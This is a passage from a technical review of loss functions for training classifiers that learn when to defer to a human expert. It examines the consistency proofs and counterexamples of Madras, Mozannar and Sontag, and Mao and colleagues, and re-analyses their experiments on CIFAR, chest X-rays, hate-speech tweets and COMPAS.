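Here $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes $\tilde s$ more like a real toss. With $\pi=0.3$ and $u=0.8$, $\tilde s$ is 0.63 at $\tau=1$ and 0.995 at $\tau=0.1$. For a fixed $u$, $\tilde s$ is smooth in $\pi$, so gradient descent can adjust the gate.

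Sampling is unnecessary for $L_{\text{gate}}$ because the loss is linear in $s$, so the formula above gives the exact average. Sampling adds noise and, at higher temperatures, bias. For example, the average of $\tilde s$ is 0.36 when $\pi=0.3$ and $\tau=1$. Mozannar and Sontag report that the code Madras and colleagues released uses the gate's probability directly, and that it handles $\gamma_{\text{defer}}$, an extra penalty for each deferral, differently from the description in the 2018 paper.

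The stopped gradient matters more. In the 2018 approach, the gate takes the model's prediction as an input, so training could change the prediction just to move the gate. Madras and colleagues suggest stopping the gradient through this input so that the model still predicts well on its own. Taken literally, this leaves the factor $1-\pi$ on the model's loss, so the model can still specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a stronger separation, in which the model trains with plain cross-entropy alongside the gate and cannot adapt to the expert. That version shares the weakness of the confidence-score method, and their complaint that the 2018 approach doesn't adapt the model to the expert depends on this version. Training on $L_{\text{gate}}$ without a stopped gradient does adapt the model.

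The objective also needs the decision-maker's probability $b$, which archived records rarely include. A radiologist, for example, writes "pneumonia" without a probability. Treating her answer as a probability of 1 makes the loss infinite the first time she is wrong. Madras and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating each decision-maker with a second classifier that received one extra piece of information. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, the extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently. The simulated decision-maker had an error rate of 24%, against 29% for the model.

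In their most informative experiment, they flipped 30% of the decision-maker's answers on defendants below the mean age, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The best gated systems were still more accurate than both the model and the decision-maker, and they deferred more often on the older defendants, where the decision-maker was reliable. Systems that learned to reject at a constant cost were less accurate at every deferral rate. This is good evidence that the gate can learn where a human is reliable, although this simulated human was easy to learn because it had two clearly separated levels of reliability.

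Mozannar and Sontag report that Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, train with the mixture-of-experts loss but defer by comparing estimates of the model's and the expert's confidence, rather than by using the gate's decision.

### Entropy in place of error

To get a version for $K$ labels that works with an ordinary archive, Mozannar and Sontag kept the log loss for the classifier and charged the expert 1 for each wrong answer:

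$$L_{mix}=-(1-\pi(x))\log p_y+\pi(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y].$$

The softmax outputs $p$ cover only the $K$ labels, and a second softmax over two gate scores, $r_0$ for answering and $r_1$ for deferring, gives $\pi$. The proof that $L_{mix}$ is not Bayes-consistent works like the one for $L_{CE}$, by considering one image at a time.

Averaged over all cases that look like $x$, the loss is

$$-(1-\pi)\sum_{i=1}^K\eta_i\log p_i+\pi(1-q).$$

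Whatever the gate does, the best label outputs are $p=\eta$, as in plain classification. The sum then becomes the entropy of the class probabilities,

$$H(\eta)=-\sum_i\eta_i\log\eta_i,$$

and what remains is $(1-\pi)H(\eta)+\pi(1-q)$. This is a straight line in $\pi$, so its lowest point lies at one end. The gate goes to 1 if the entropy exceeds the expert's error $1-q$, and to 0 if it is smaller. The Bayes rule compares $1-q$ with the classifier's error, $1-\max_y\eta_y$, and not with its entropy.

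For an image with $\eta=(0.9,0.1)$ and an expert who is wrong 20% of the time, the entropy is $0.095+0.230=0.325$, which is above 0.2, so the system defers. The classifier would have been wrong only 10% of the time, so minimising $L_{mix}$ doubles the error on such images.

The mistake always has this direction. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, $-\log t\ge 1-t$ with natural logarithms, and therefore

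$$H(\eta)\ \ge\ \sum_i\eta_i(1-\eta_i)\ =\ 1-\sum_i\eta_i^2\ \ge\ 1-\max_i\eta_i.$$

The last step holds because $\sum_i\eta_i^2$ is at most $\max_i\eta_i\sum_i\eta_i$. The entropy is thus never below the classifier's error, and the two are equal only when the label is certain. A system that minimises $L_{mix}$ defers every image that the Bayes rule defers, plus some that it should keep. With two labels the difference looks like this:

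| Top class probability | Bayes rule defers if expert error is at most | $L_{mix}$ defers if expert error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 |

With two labels, the excess error on an image is at most $\log(1+1/e)=0.313$. With more labels it can be much larger, because entropy can exceed 1 and an error rate cannot. For example, if the top label of ten has probability 0.75 and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.11, so the system would defer even to an expert who is always wrong.

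Rescaling the classifier's loss can't fix the rule. Suppose the expert is wrong 25% of the time. The system should keep an image with $\eta=(0.8,0.1,0.1)$, where the classifier's error is 0.2, and defer one with $\eta=(0.7,0.3,0)$, where it is 0.3. But the first image has the higher entropy, 0.639 against 0.611, so any multiple of the entropy that defers the second image also defers the first. Changing the base of the logarithm, which hardly matters for $L_{CE}$, also rescales the entropy. In base 2, the entropy of $(0.9,0.1)$ is 0.469, and the system defers even more than with the natural logarithm.

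Mozannar and Sontag note that more information about the expert would not help, because the problem is how the loss treats the classifier. Using the 0-1 loss for the classifier would make the objective consistent, but gradient descent could not optimize it. The smooth loss $1-p_y$ also makes the objective consistent. The optimal label outputs then put all their mass on the most probable label, so the classifier's expected loss is $1-\max_y\eta_y$ and the gate makes the same comparison as the Bayes rule. With this smooth loss, the objective equals the expected cost $L_{\text{exp}}$ if we treat $(1-\pi)p_i$ and $\pi$ as the outputs of a single softmax over $K+1$ actions.

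$L_{\text{gate}}$, with the expert's own log loss, can also defer too rarely. Suppose a cautious radiologist is always right about images with $\eta=(0.9,0.1)$ but never gives her answer a probability above 0.6. Her log loss is at least 0.511 and the classifier's is 0.325, so the system keeps these images, although deferring them would reduce errors. This is a fault only if the hospital wants few errors. If it wants good probabilities, log loss is the right objective, and her 0.6 is a poor forecast.

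### A baseline that almost never deferred

Mozannar and Sontag also trained a mixture-of-experts system on CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who are perfect on the first $k$ of the ten classes and guess at random on the others.

| $k$ | 1 to 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System accuracy | 90.40% | 94.48% | 95.09% | 100% |

The constant 90.40% is roughly the accuracy of the classifier alone, because the system almost never deferred. With $k=7$, the same network trained with $L_{CE}$ reached 96.49%. For $k=8$ and $k=9$, the better figures come from around epoch 100 of 200, when the classifier handled 46% and 40% of the images. By the last epoch, those systems had stopped deferring too.

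This is the opposite of what the theorem predicts, since minimising $L_{mix}$ can only lead to too much deferral. Mozannar and Sontag list the failure under consistency in their main text, but their appendix gives a more convincing explanation. A large network eventually memorises its training images, so the classifier's training loss falls to nearly zero while the expert's loss stays the same. The gate can then keep the training loss low by never deferring.

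This follows from the gate's gradient. On the classes where the expert is perfect, the advantage of deferring equals the classifier's loss, which vanishes as training goes on. On the other classes the expert's loss is large, and every step pushes the gate towards keeping the image. Because all images share the same weights, this push carries over to the classes where the expert is perfect, and nothing is left to oppose it there. At the intermediate checkpoints the classifier was right on about 89.4% of the images it kept and about 86% of all images, a small difference. Mozannar and Sontag conclude that the gate was responding to the expert's loss and not to the classifier's.

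The baseline did not use $L_{mix}$ as stated, either. It stayed close to the 2018 objective, which needs the expert's log loss, but the data contained only her answers. Mozannar and Sontag therefore assigned her a loss near zero for a right answer and $-\log(1/10)=2.30$ for a wrong one, as if a wrong expert had spread her probability evenly over the ten classes. They had also tried training a network to predict the expert's answers, which failed because random guesses make very noisy labels. With a loss of 2.30 for wrong answers, the system is no longer guaranteed to err only by deferring too often. On an image with $\eta=(0.6,0.4)$ and an expert error of 0.35, the expert's average loss is 0.81 and the entropy is 0.67, so the system keeps the image. It should defer, because the classifier's error is at least 0.4.

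Even so, inconsistency cannot explain the result, because the minimiser of the average loss makes the right decisions for this expert. On the first $k$ classes her loss is practically zero, so the minimiser defers. On the others her average loss is $0.9\times2.30=2.07$, far above the label entropy for a reasonably clear photograph, so the minimiser does not defer. The system failed because it never learned how often its classifier errs on new images. Comparing error counts instead of log losses would not have helped, since the network's error on the training images was also zero.

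The run is better evidence about overfitting. $L_{CE}$ is less exposed to it because its second term, $-\log p_\bot$, encourages deferral whenever the expert is right, however well the classifier has fitted the case. Mozannar and Sontag suggest, but did not test, training the classifier and the rejector on different data, so that the rejector learns from the classifier's loss on unseen cases.

### Realizable consistency

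The gate has one advantage over $L_{CE}$, which appears when the model is restricted. Let $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal R$ be the families from which training chooses the classifier and the rejector. Suppose some pair in these families makes no errors for a given population and expert. Mozannar and Sontag call a surrogate realizable $(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)$-consistent if, for every such population and expert and each $\epsilon>0$, there is a $\delta>0$ such that any pair whose surrogate loss is within $\delta$ of the lowest value in the families has a system error of at most $\epsilon$. Unlike Bayes-consistency, this property covers restricted models, but only on problems that they can solve perfectly.

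$L_{mix}$ has this property if multiplying the scores of any model in the class by a positive number always gives another model in the class. Linear models and ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

The system error is at most a constant times $L_{mix}$. If the system keeps a case and gets it wrong, $1-\pi$ is at least 1/2 and $p_y$ is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\tfrac12\log 2$. If it defers to an expert who is wrong, the loss is at least 1/2. The error is therefore at most twice the loss with base-2 logarithms, the factor in Mozannar and Sontag's proof, and at most $2/\log 2\approx2.89$ times the loss with natural logarithms.

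Second, the lowest value of $L_{mix}$ is zero whenever an error-free pair exists. Multiplying that pair's gate scores by a growing number drives $\pi$ to 1 on deferred images and to 0 on the others. The loss on the deferred images then goes to 0, because the expert is right on all of them and the weight on the classifier's loss goes to 0. Multiplying the label scores as well drives the loss to 0 on the images that the system keeps, because the true label has the highest score there and its output goes to 1. If the lowest value is zero, any pair whose loss is within $\delta$ of it has an error of at most $2.89\,\delta$.

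Mozannar and Sontag multiply both sets of scores by the same number and then take the limit inside the average. This step can fail when many images lie close to the gate's boundary, because the classifier's log loss on deferred images grows with the multiplier. Their result still holds, since scaling the gate first avoids the problem.

On the square with four clusters, $L_{CE}$ leads to an error of 40%. Suppose the logit of "pneumonia" is 5 above that of "normal" in the top clusters and 5 below it in the bottom ones, and $r_1-r_0$ is 10 on the right and −10 on the left. The classifier is wrong on both right-hand clusters, where its log loss is 5.0, but the gate gives that loss a weight of only 0.00005, whereas $L_{CE}$ would count it in full. The average $L_{mix}$ is 0.003, and larger scores bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

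Mozannar and colleagues showed that neither $L_{CE}$ nor the one-vs-all loss is realizable consistent, as the square also shows. Mao, Mohri and Zhong point out in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that this differs from ordinary classification, where a consistency bound for a restricted family of models implies realizable consistency. In ordinary classification, a perfect classifier with large enough scores has almost no cross-entropy loss, so the minimizability gap vanishes. In deferral the gap can remain, as it does for $L_{CE}$ on the square.

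Mao and colleagues attribute the property to the 2018 loss, but the proof is for $L_{\text{mix}}$. The example of the cautious radiologist shows that $L_{\text{gate}}$ does not have it. If every image has $\eta=(0.9,0.1)$, deferring every image gives no errors, but minimising $L_{\text{gate}}$ leads to keeping every image and misclassifying 10% of them.

The guarantee also does not ensure that training finds the minimum. $L_{mix}$ is convex in the label logits for a fixed gate, but it is not jointly convex in the gate and label logits. Mozannar and colleagues found that their mixture-of-experts baseline did not get close to zero error on simulated data where a linear classifier and rejector could achieve it.

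### Losses that claim both kinds of consistency

In 2023, whether a loss could be both Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent was an open problem. Mozannar and colleagues had a candidate, $L_{RS}$, which is twice the loss $-\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\bot\big)$ from the comparison on the square. They proved that it is realizable-consistent but could not determine whether it is Bayes-consistent.

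$L_{RS}$ is closely related to the mixture of experts. Let $\pi=p_\bot$, and let $a$ be the true label's share of the label outputs, so that $p_y=(1-\pi)a$. If we treat the expert's answer as a probability $b$ for the true label, 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, the expression inside the logarithm is $(1-\pi)a+\pi b$. $L_{RS}$ is therefore twice the log loss of the averaged probability, a form that Madras and colleagues did not use. It stays finite when the expert is wrong, so she doesn't have to report probabilities.

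Mao and colleagues derive a family of losses containing both $L_{RS}$ and $L_{\text{exp}}$ from an identity for the system's error. If the expert is wrong, the system errs unless its action is $y$. If the expert is right, it errs unless its action is $y$ or $\bot$. They replace the error with $\Psi(p_y)$ in the first case and $\Psi(p_y+p_\bot)$ in the second, where $\Psi$ is a decreasing function with $\Psi(1)=0$. Choosing $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ gives $L_{RS}$, and $\Psi(t)=1-t$ gives $L_{\text{exp}}$.

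The proof of realizable consistency assumes that $\Psi(2/3)$ is positive. When the expert is right and the system errs, some third action has an output at least as large as both $p_y$ and $p_\bot$. Those two therefore sum to at most 2/3, and the loss in this case is at least $\Psi(2/3)$. The rest of the argument uses the same scaling idea as the proof for $L_{mix}$.

They also state that the losses with $-\log t$ and with $(1-t^s)/s$, for $s$ between 0 and 1, are Bayes-consistent when the cost of deferring is the expert's error. A small example contradicts this for $-\log t$. On some image, "normal" has probability 0.6 and "pneumonia" 0.4, and the expert always answers "normal". The average loss is

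$$-0.6\log\big(p_{\text{normal}}+p_\bot\big)-0.4\log p_{\text{pneumonia}},$$

which is lowest when $p_{\text{pneumonia}}=0.4$ and the other two outputs sum to 0.6. Nothing fixes how those two divide the 0.6. If each gets 0.3, the loss is at its minimum, and yet "pneumonia" has the largest output. The system then errs on 60% of such images, when answering "normal" or deferring would err on 40%. "Normal" and $\bot$ have split the vote.

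The same failure can occur when the loss has a single minimum, with no freedom to divide the 0.6. Suppose the expert is right on 98% of the normal images and 6% of the pneumonias, so that $q=0.612$ and the best action is to defer. The minimum then has outputs of 0.333 for "normal", 0.390 for "pneumonia" and 0.277 for $\bot$. The system answers "pneumonia", again with an error of 60%, whereas deferring would give 38.8%. The losses with $s$ between 0 and 1 have the same problem when the class probabilities are closer together. For example, if $s=0.7$, the expert always answers "normal" and the class probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, one minimiser has outputs of 0.283, 0.434 and 0.283, in the same order.

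The claim does hold for $\Psi(t)=1-t$, where Mao and colleagues' bound agrees with the one derived earlier for $L_{\text{exp}}$. This loss therefore has both kinds of consistency, but its gradient almost vanishes on confident mistakes. No convex loss could do better, at least for linear models. Mozannar and colleagues observe that a convex loss that provably solved every error-free linear problem would contradict their hardness result.

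In the table, "right or wrong" means that training needs to know only whether the expert's answer was correct on each case.

| Objective | Outputs | Convex in the logits | Expert data | Bayes-consistent | Realizable-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{gate}}$ (Madras and colleagues) | label probabilities and a gate | no | her probability for the true label | no | no |
| $L_{mix}$ (Mozannar and Sontag) | $K$ label scores and two gate scores | only for a fixed gate | right or wrong | no | yes |
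| $L_{CE}$ (Mozannar and Sontag) | $K+1$ scores | yes | right or wrong | yes | no |
| $L_{\text{OvA}}$ (Verma and Nalisnick) | $K+1$ scores | yes | right or wrong | yes | no |
| $L_{RS}$ (Mozannar and colleagues) | $K+1$ scores | no | right or wrong | claimed, but fails in the example above | yes |
| $L_{\text{exp}}$ (Mao and colleagues, with $\Psi(t)=1-t$) | $K+1$ scores | no | right or wrong | yes | yes |

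## What the experiments found

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag tested $L_{CE}$ on simulated data, photographs, tweets and chest X-rays. The main baseline was the confidence-score method, which trains a classifier and a model of the expert separately and compares their confidences. Both methods are Bayes-consistent, meaning that they reach the Bayes rule with unlimited data and unrestricted models, so any gap between them must come from limited models, limited data or the details of training. In several tests, the best version of the new loss was inconsistent. It used $\alpha$ below 1, which gives the true label less weight on cases that the expert gets right.

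### Linear models on simulated data

The simplest test used 200 random versions of the two-group problem. Each had ten input variables, two labels, and a normal distribution of points for every combination of group and label. The group sizes and the distributions' centres and spreads were random, and there were 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. The expert followed the best possible rule for one group, and the classifier and rejector were each limited to a flat boundary.

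Mozannar and Sontag tried $\alpha=0$, 0.5 and 1, and $\alpha=0$ did best. Its average lead in system accuracy, in percentage points, was:

| Rival | Lead of $\alpha=0$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-score method | 6.39 | 3.71 to 9.06 |
| Mixture-of-experts objective | 2.01 | 0.14 to 4.06 |
| Oracle that knows the groups | 0.22 | −1.71 to 2.15 |

The oracle trains its classifier only on the group the expert does not cover, and its rejector to separate the groups. Matching the oracle means that the system found this division of labour without seeing the group labels.

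With $\alpha=0.5$ or 1, the model no longer beat the confidence-score method, because it is still trained to fit the true label everywhere, as on the four-cluster square. The mixture objective, which is inconsistent but discounts the classifier's loss on deferred cases, beat the confidence-score method by about 4.4 points. The experiment is good evidence for training the classifier and rejector jointly when the models are simple, but the consistent loss did not produce that benefit here.

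### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. The simulated expert is perfect on the first $k$ classes and guesses on the rest, so it classifies about $9k+10$ per cent of the photographs correctly. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened their network by making it smaller and leaving out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). It reached 90.47% accuracy on its own, while a tuned network of the same type can reach 96.2%.

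They added a rival called the learned oracle, a network that learns to recognise the first $k$ classes and defers exactly those images. System accuracy, in per cent, was:

| $k$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone (by design) | 19 | 37 | 55 | 64 | 73 | 82 | 91 |
| $L_{CE}$ ($\alpha=1$) | 90.41 | 91.47 | 93.40 | 95.06 | 96.49 | 97.30 | 97.70 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 90.92 | 91.94 | 93.66 | 96.03 | 97.11 | 98.25 | 99.00 |
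| Confidence-score method | 90.47 | 90.71 | 92.52 | 94.15 | 95.50 | 97.35 | 98.05 |
| Learned oracle | 89.54 | 89.48 | 90.64 | 93.25 | 95.28 | 96.52 | 98.16 |

At $k=5$, $L_{CE}$ leads the confidence-score method by 0.88 points. At $k=1$, 8 and 9 it is slightly behind. The table has no error bars, but with 10,000 test images the standard error of an accuracy near 93% is about a quarter of a point, not counting variation between training runs. The differences at $k=1$ and $k=8$ are negligible, and the one at $k=9$ could be due to chance. The lead in the middle of the table is small but probably real.

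The inconsistent version with $\alpha=0.5$ beat $L_{CE}$ for every $k$ from 1 to 9. Mozannar and Sontag report that their method beat the confidence-score method by an average of 1.01 points, but averaging their full table over all ten experts gives 0.99 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.45 for $\alpha=1$. They point out that a low $\alpha$ pushes the model to defer wherever the expert is right, which suits an expert who is perfect on some classes and useless on the others, though few real experts are like that.

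The learned oracle should do well, because deferring the first $k$ classes is the best rule if the classifier is nearly perfect on the others. But the oracle ignores the classifier's confidence. At $k=5$ the expert was right on 89.33% of the images the oracle deferred, so roughly one deferred image in eight came from a class where the expert guesses.

#### Training on fewer images

The largest gap on CIFAR-10 appeared when training data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and $k=5$, $L_{CE}$ reached 70.12% and the confidence-score method 62.33%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to sample complexity, the amount of data a method needs, since the confidence-score method has to train two networks and theirs only one. Coverage and the classifier's accuracy on the images it kept suggest a further reason:

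| Training images | Coverage, $L_{CE}$ | Coverage, confidence | Accuracy on kept images, $L_{CE}$ | Accuracy on kept images, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.7% | 69.3% | 62.8% | 50.3% |
| 2,000 | 35.9% | 72.9% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| 10,000 | 46.5% | 65.9% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| 50,000 | 71.4% | 72.1% | 95.4% | 92.5% |

The confidence-score method kept about 70% of the images however little its classifier had learned, while $L_{CE}$ kept few at first and more as its classifier improved. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because an ordinary classifier that has memorised its training images gives them a confidence near 1 and tends to be overconfident on new ones. A network that has memorised the same images under $L_{CE}$ still has a strong tendency to defer.

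If this is right, recalibrating the classifier's confidence might close part of the gap. Mozannar and Sontag describe doing this only for the baselines in their X-ray experiments. The result shows that $L_{CE}$ is more robust with little data than the uncalibrated version of the competing method, which is useful but unrelated to the consistency theorem.

#### One hundred classes

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images in 100 classes. The simulated expert is right 94% of the time on the first $k$ classes and guesses on the rest. The network alone, this time trained with data augmentation, reaches 79.28% accuracy.

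| $k$ | System, $L_{CE}$ | System, confidence | Coverage, $L_{CE}$ | Coverage, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.67% | 78.48% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| 30 | 81.02% | 79.67% | 84.8% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 83.80% | 81.92% | 74.5% | 86.7% |
| 70 | 87.58% | 85.15% | 62.2% | 79.6% |
| 90 | 91.81% | 90.31% | 52.2% | 72.4% |
| 100 | 94.59% | 94.74% | 49.1% | 63.3% |

For $k$ from 30 to 90, $L_{CE}$ led by an average of 1.60 points. It also deferred more images at every $k$ and chose them better. At $k=50$, it deferred about twice as many images as the confidence-score method, and the expert was right on 76% of them, compared with 64% for the confidence-score method. At $k=10$, where the expert knows little, both systems were slightly worse than the network alone.

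### Annotators with real error patterns

CIFAR10H contains about fifty crowdworkers' answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by drawing one of these answers at random for each image, so the simulated annotator's errors are real human errors made by different people. It is right 95.22% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 91.0% on cats to 97.8% on horses.

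The experiment also simulates a hospital that has many labelled images but few answers from its expert. Mozannar and Sontag trained on half of the 10,000 images, with annotator answers, and tested on the other half. They also had 50,000 training images with labels but no annotator answers. In one version, they used their method of filling in missing answers with a small model. In another, they trained on the 50,000 images first and then fine-tuned on the 5,000 with answers. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits.

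| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier on kept images | Annotator on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{CE}$, filled-in answers | 96.29 ± 0.25% | 51.7% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| $L_{CE}$, two steps | 96.03 ± 0.21% | 60.8% | 98.1% | 92.8% |
| Confidence-score method | 95.09 ± 0.40% | 79.5% | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| Annotator alone | 95.22% | 0% | – | 95.2% |

The confidence-score method did no better than sending every image to the annotator, but it cut the annotator's work by four fifths. $L_{CE}$ did about one point better than the annotator but needed the annotator's answers for nearly half of the images. Which system is preferable depends on the cost of each answer, which the comparison leaves out.

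Training one network instead of two can't explain the lead here, because the version with filled-in answers also uses a second model. The annotator is right 95.22% of the time, so that model had only about 240 errors to learn from in 5,000 images. The two versions of $L_{CE}$ differ by no more than the spread between splits, so filling in the answers was probably not essential either.

### Hate speech and the gap between groups

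For text, Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. An existing language model estimated whether each tweet was in African-American English, and a simulated expert gave the correct label with a probability set separately for those tweets and the rest. They tested a "fair" expert with a probability of 0.9 for both groups and two experts with 0.75 for one group and 0.9 for the other.

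Accuracy was nearly the same for all methods. With the fair expert, $L_{CE}$ reached 93.36% and the confidence-score method 93.22%, while an oracle that knows the expert's two probabilities and each tweet's group reached 93.57%. With the expert who is weaker on African-American English, the figures were 92.91%, 92.42% and 93.22%, in the same order. With the third expert, $L_{CE}$ reached 90.42%, slightly below the confidence-score method's 90.60%. The expert's reliability has only two levels here, and the oracle's small lead leaves little room for improvement.

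The errors did not fall equally on the two groups. Mozannar and Sontag measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless tweets that a system flags as hateful or offensive, and subtracted the rate for other tweets from the rate for African-American English. The gaps were:

| | Fair expert | Expert weaker on African-American English | Expert weaker on other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
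| Classifier alone | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| $L_{CE}$ | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Confidence-score method | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Oracle | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

With the fair expert, the confidence-score method had a gap twice the classifier's and about fifteen times the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag cite earlier work showing that fair components do not always make a fair system.

An invented example shows how deferral can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 10 of 100 other harmless tweets. If its confidence is low on those 10, the system defers them to an expert who is right nine times out of ten, and only one stays flagged. If its confidence is high on the 30, the system doesn't defer them, and they all stay flagged. The system makes fewer mistakes overall, but the gap grows from 20 percentage points to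 29.

$L_{CE}$ had a smaller gap than the confidence-score method for two of the experts and a larger one for the third, so the experiment doesn't favour either method on fairness. The loss counts errors without regard to whom they affect, so total errors can fall while the gap widens.

### Chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist

CheXpert contains over 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels that a program extracted from the radiology reports. Mozannar and Sontag treated five findings as separate yes-or-no tasks: collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), consolidation, fluid in the lungs (edema) and fluid around them (pleural effusion). They simulated a radiologist who is right with probability $p$ when the image shows support devices and with probability $q \le p$ otherwise.

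Accuracy is a poor measure when most patients don't have the condition, since a system that always answers "no" would score well. The experiment therefore used AU-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The experiment measured the combined system's AU-ROC at every level of coverage.

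With $q=0.7$ and $p=1$, the lead of $L_{CE}^{\alpha}$ over the confidence-score method was:

| Finding | Lead in best AU-ROC at any coverage | Lead averaged over all coverages |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Edema | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Consolidation | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Atelectasis | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.027 | 0.014 |

A baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence, without accounting for the radiologist, trailed by roughly twice as much. Both baselines had calibrated confidences this time, but tuning favoured the new loss, since Mozannar and Sontag chose $\alpha$ separately for each finding to maximise the system's AU-ROC on validation data. The figures are therefore for a tuned and generally inconsistent loss.

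They say that the lead grows with the difference between $p$ and $q$. For $q=0.7$, the lead in the best AU-ROC grows, but the average lead over all coverages shows no steady trend. A radiologist with $p=q=0.7$ is equally reliable on every image, so there is nothing about her to adapt to, yet the average lead was still between 0.001 and 0.024, depending on the finding. Part of the gain must therefore come from the training procedure or the tuning rather than from learning where the radiologist is strong.

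On the images that the classifier keeps, the baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence has the best accuracy, as expected, but not the best AU-ROC. Because most images are negative, the classifier has very high confidence in its negative predictions, and the baseline never defers them. The positives that the classifier confidently misses therefore stay in the kept set and lower the AU-ROC.

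With smaller training sets, $L_{CE}^{\alpha}$ stayed ahead of the baselines, and it kept improving with more data after they had levelled off. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that the image contains everything needed for the label, so a good enough classifier would never need the radiologist. A second test addresses this by hiding the left part of every X-ray, which lowered all the results, but the gaps between the methods remained. The simulated radiologist's advantage comes from a rule tied to a visible object, and real radiologists' errors are unlikely to be so easy to spot.

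### What the generalisation bound covers

The small-data results show why it matters how many cases a system needs, and Mozannar and Sontag have a theorem on this for problems with two labels. It concerns the classifier and rejector that together make the fewest errors on an archive of $n$ cases. With high probability, their combined error on new cases exceeds that of the best pair in the classifier and rejector families by at most the sum of several terms.

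Two of these terms measure the Rademacher complexity of the families of classifiers and rejectors, which is how well the best member of a family can match random coin flips on $n$ cases. A family that can match any pattern of flips can also fit chance patterns in the archive. A third term is the complexity of the rejectors computed on only half as many cases as the expert gets wrong, which is 500 if the expert errs on 10% of 10,000 cases. The remaining terms allow for an unlucky sample and add about 2.7 percentage points in this example at 95% confidence.

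Complexity usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the third term is about 4.5 times what it would be on all 10,000 cases. Mozannar and Sontag take the bound as evidence that deferring to an expert needs more data than rejecting at a constant cost. This evidence is weak, because the term grows as the expert improves only due to a step in the proof that replaces the expert's error rate with 1. If we keep the error rate, the term falls to about 0.3 times the complexity on all the cases, and it shrinks as the expert improves.

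Training with $L_{CE}$ does not minimise the error count on the archive, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the networks in these experiments.

### $L_{CE}$ as a baseline in later work

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues minimised the error count directly for linear models. They wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem with both yes-or-no and ordinary numerical variables, for which commercial solvers exist. They compared this method with their loss $L_{RS}$ and six older methods. On each dataset, they gave all the gradient-trained methods the same learning rate and number of epochs, and they tuned $\alpha$ for $L_{CE}$ over 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

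Only the exact search and $L_{RS}$ came near zero error on simulated data where some pair of classifier and deferral rule makes no errors. A noisier simulation with 1,000 training cases better shows the size of the gap between methods. In that simulation, the best classifier errs on 5% of the cases it should keep, and the expert errs on 10% of the cases that should be deferred to her.

| Method | Test error |
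|---|---|
| Best possible pair | 7.5% |
| Exact search | 11.2% |
| $L_{RS}$ | 17.8% |
| $L_{CE}$, tuned $\alpha$ | 21.4% |

The tuned $L_{CE}$ was the best of the older methods. The exact search was 3.7 points above the optimum because it had only 1,000 cases. $L_{CE}$ was a further 10 points above the exact search because of its loss function and training.

On CIFAR-10, with the same simulated experts as in 2020 and a small three-layer network, $L_{RS}$ beat the next best method by 0.8 points on average and 2.8 at most. Mozannar and colleagues then tested it on data with answers from real people: CIFAR-10H, 1,200 distorted photographs from ImageNet, the hate-speech tweets, 1,000 defendants from COMPAS, and 4,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A tuned version of $L_{RS}$ was competitive with the best older method on each task, a much weaker claim than the one for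 simulated data. One would expect this if real problems seldom have an error-free pair.

For two of the four X-ray findings (fractures, and nodules or masses), no method produced a team better than the radiologist alone. In the X-ray and tweet experiments, the true label is a consensus of several annotators, and the expert is one of them, picked at random. If the expert's own vote counted towards the consensus, her accuracy is somewhat overstated, which makes her harder to beat.

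Two later papers test the version of $L_{CE}$ for several experts, which has one term for each expert who is right. In 2025, Mao and colleagues compared it with their multi-expert generalisation of the expected-cost loss. They simulated two experts, one always right on the first 30% of the classes and the other on the next 30%, and averaged five runs on four image datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, $L_{CE}$ version | Accuracy, new loss | Coverage, $L_{CE}$ version | Coverage, new loss |
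|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.98 ± 0.09% | 92.21 ± 0.18% | 66.6% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.93 ± 0.22% | 65.39 ± 0.31% | 49.2% | 34.4% |
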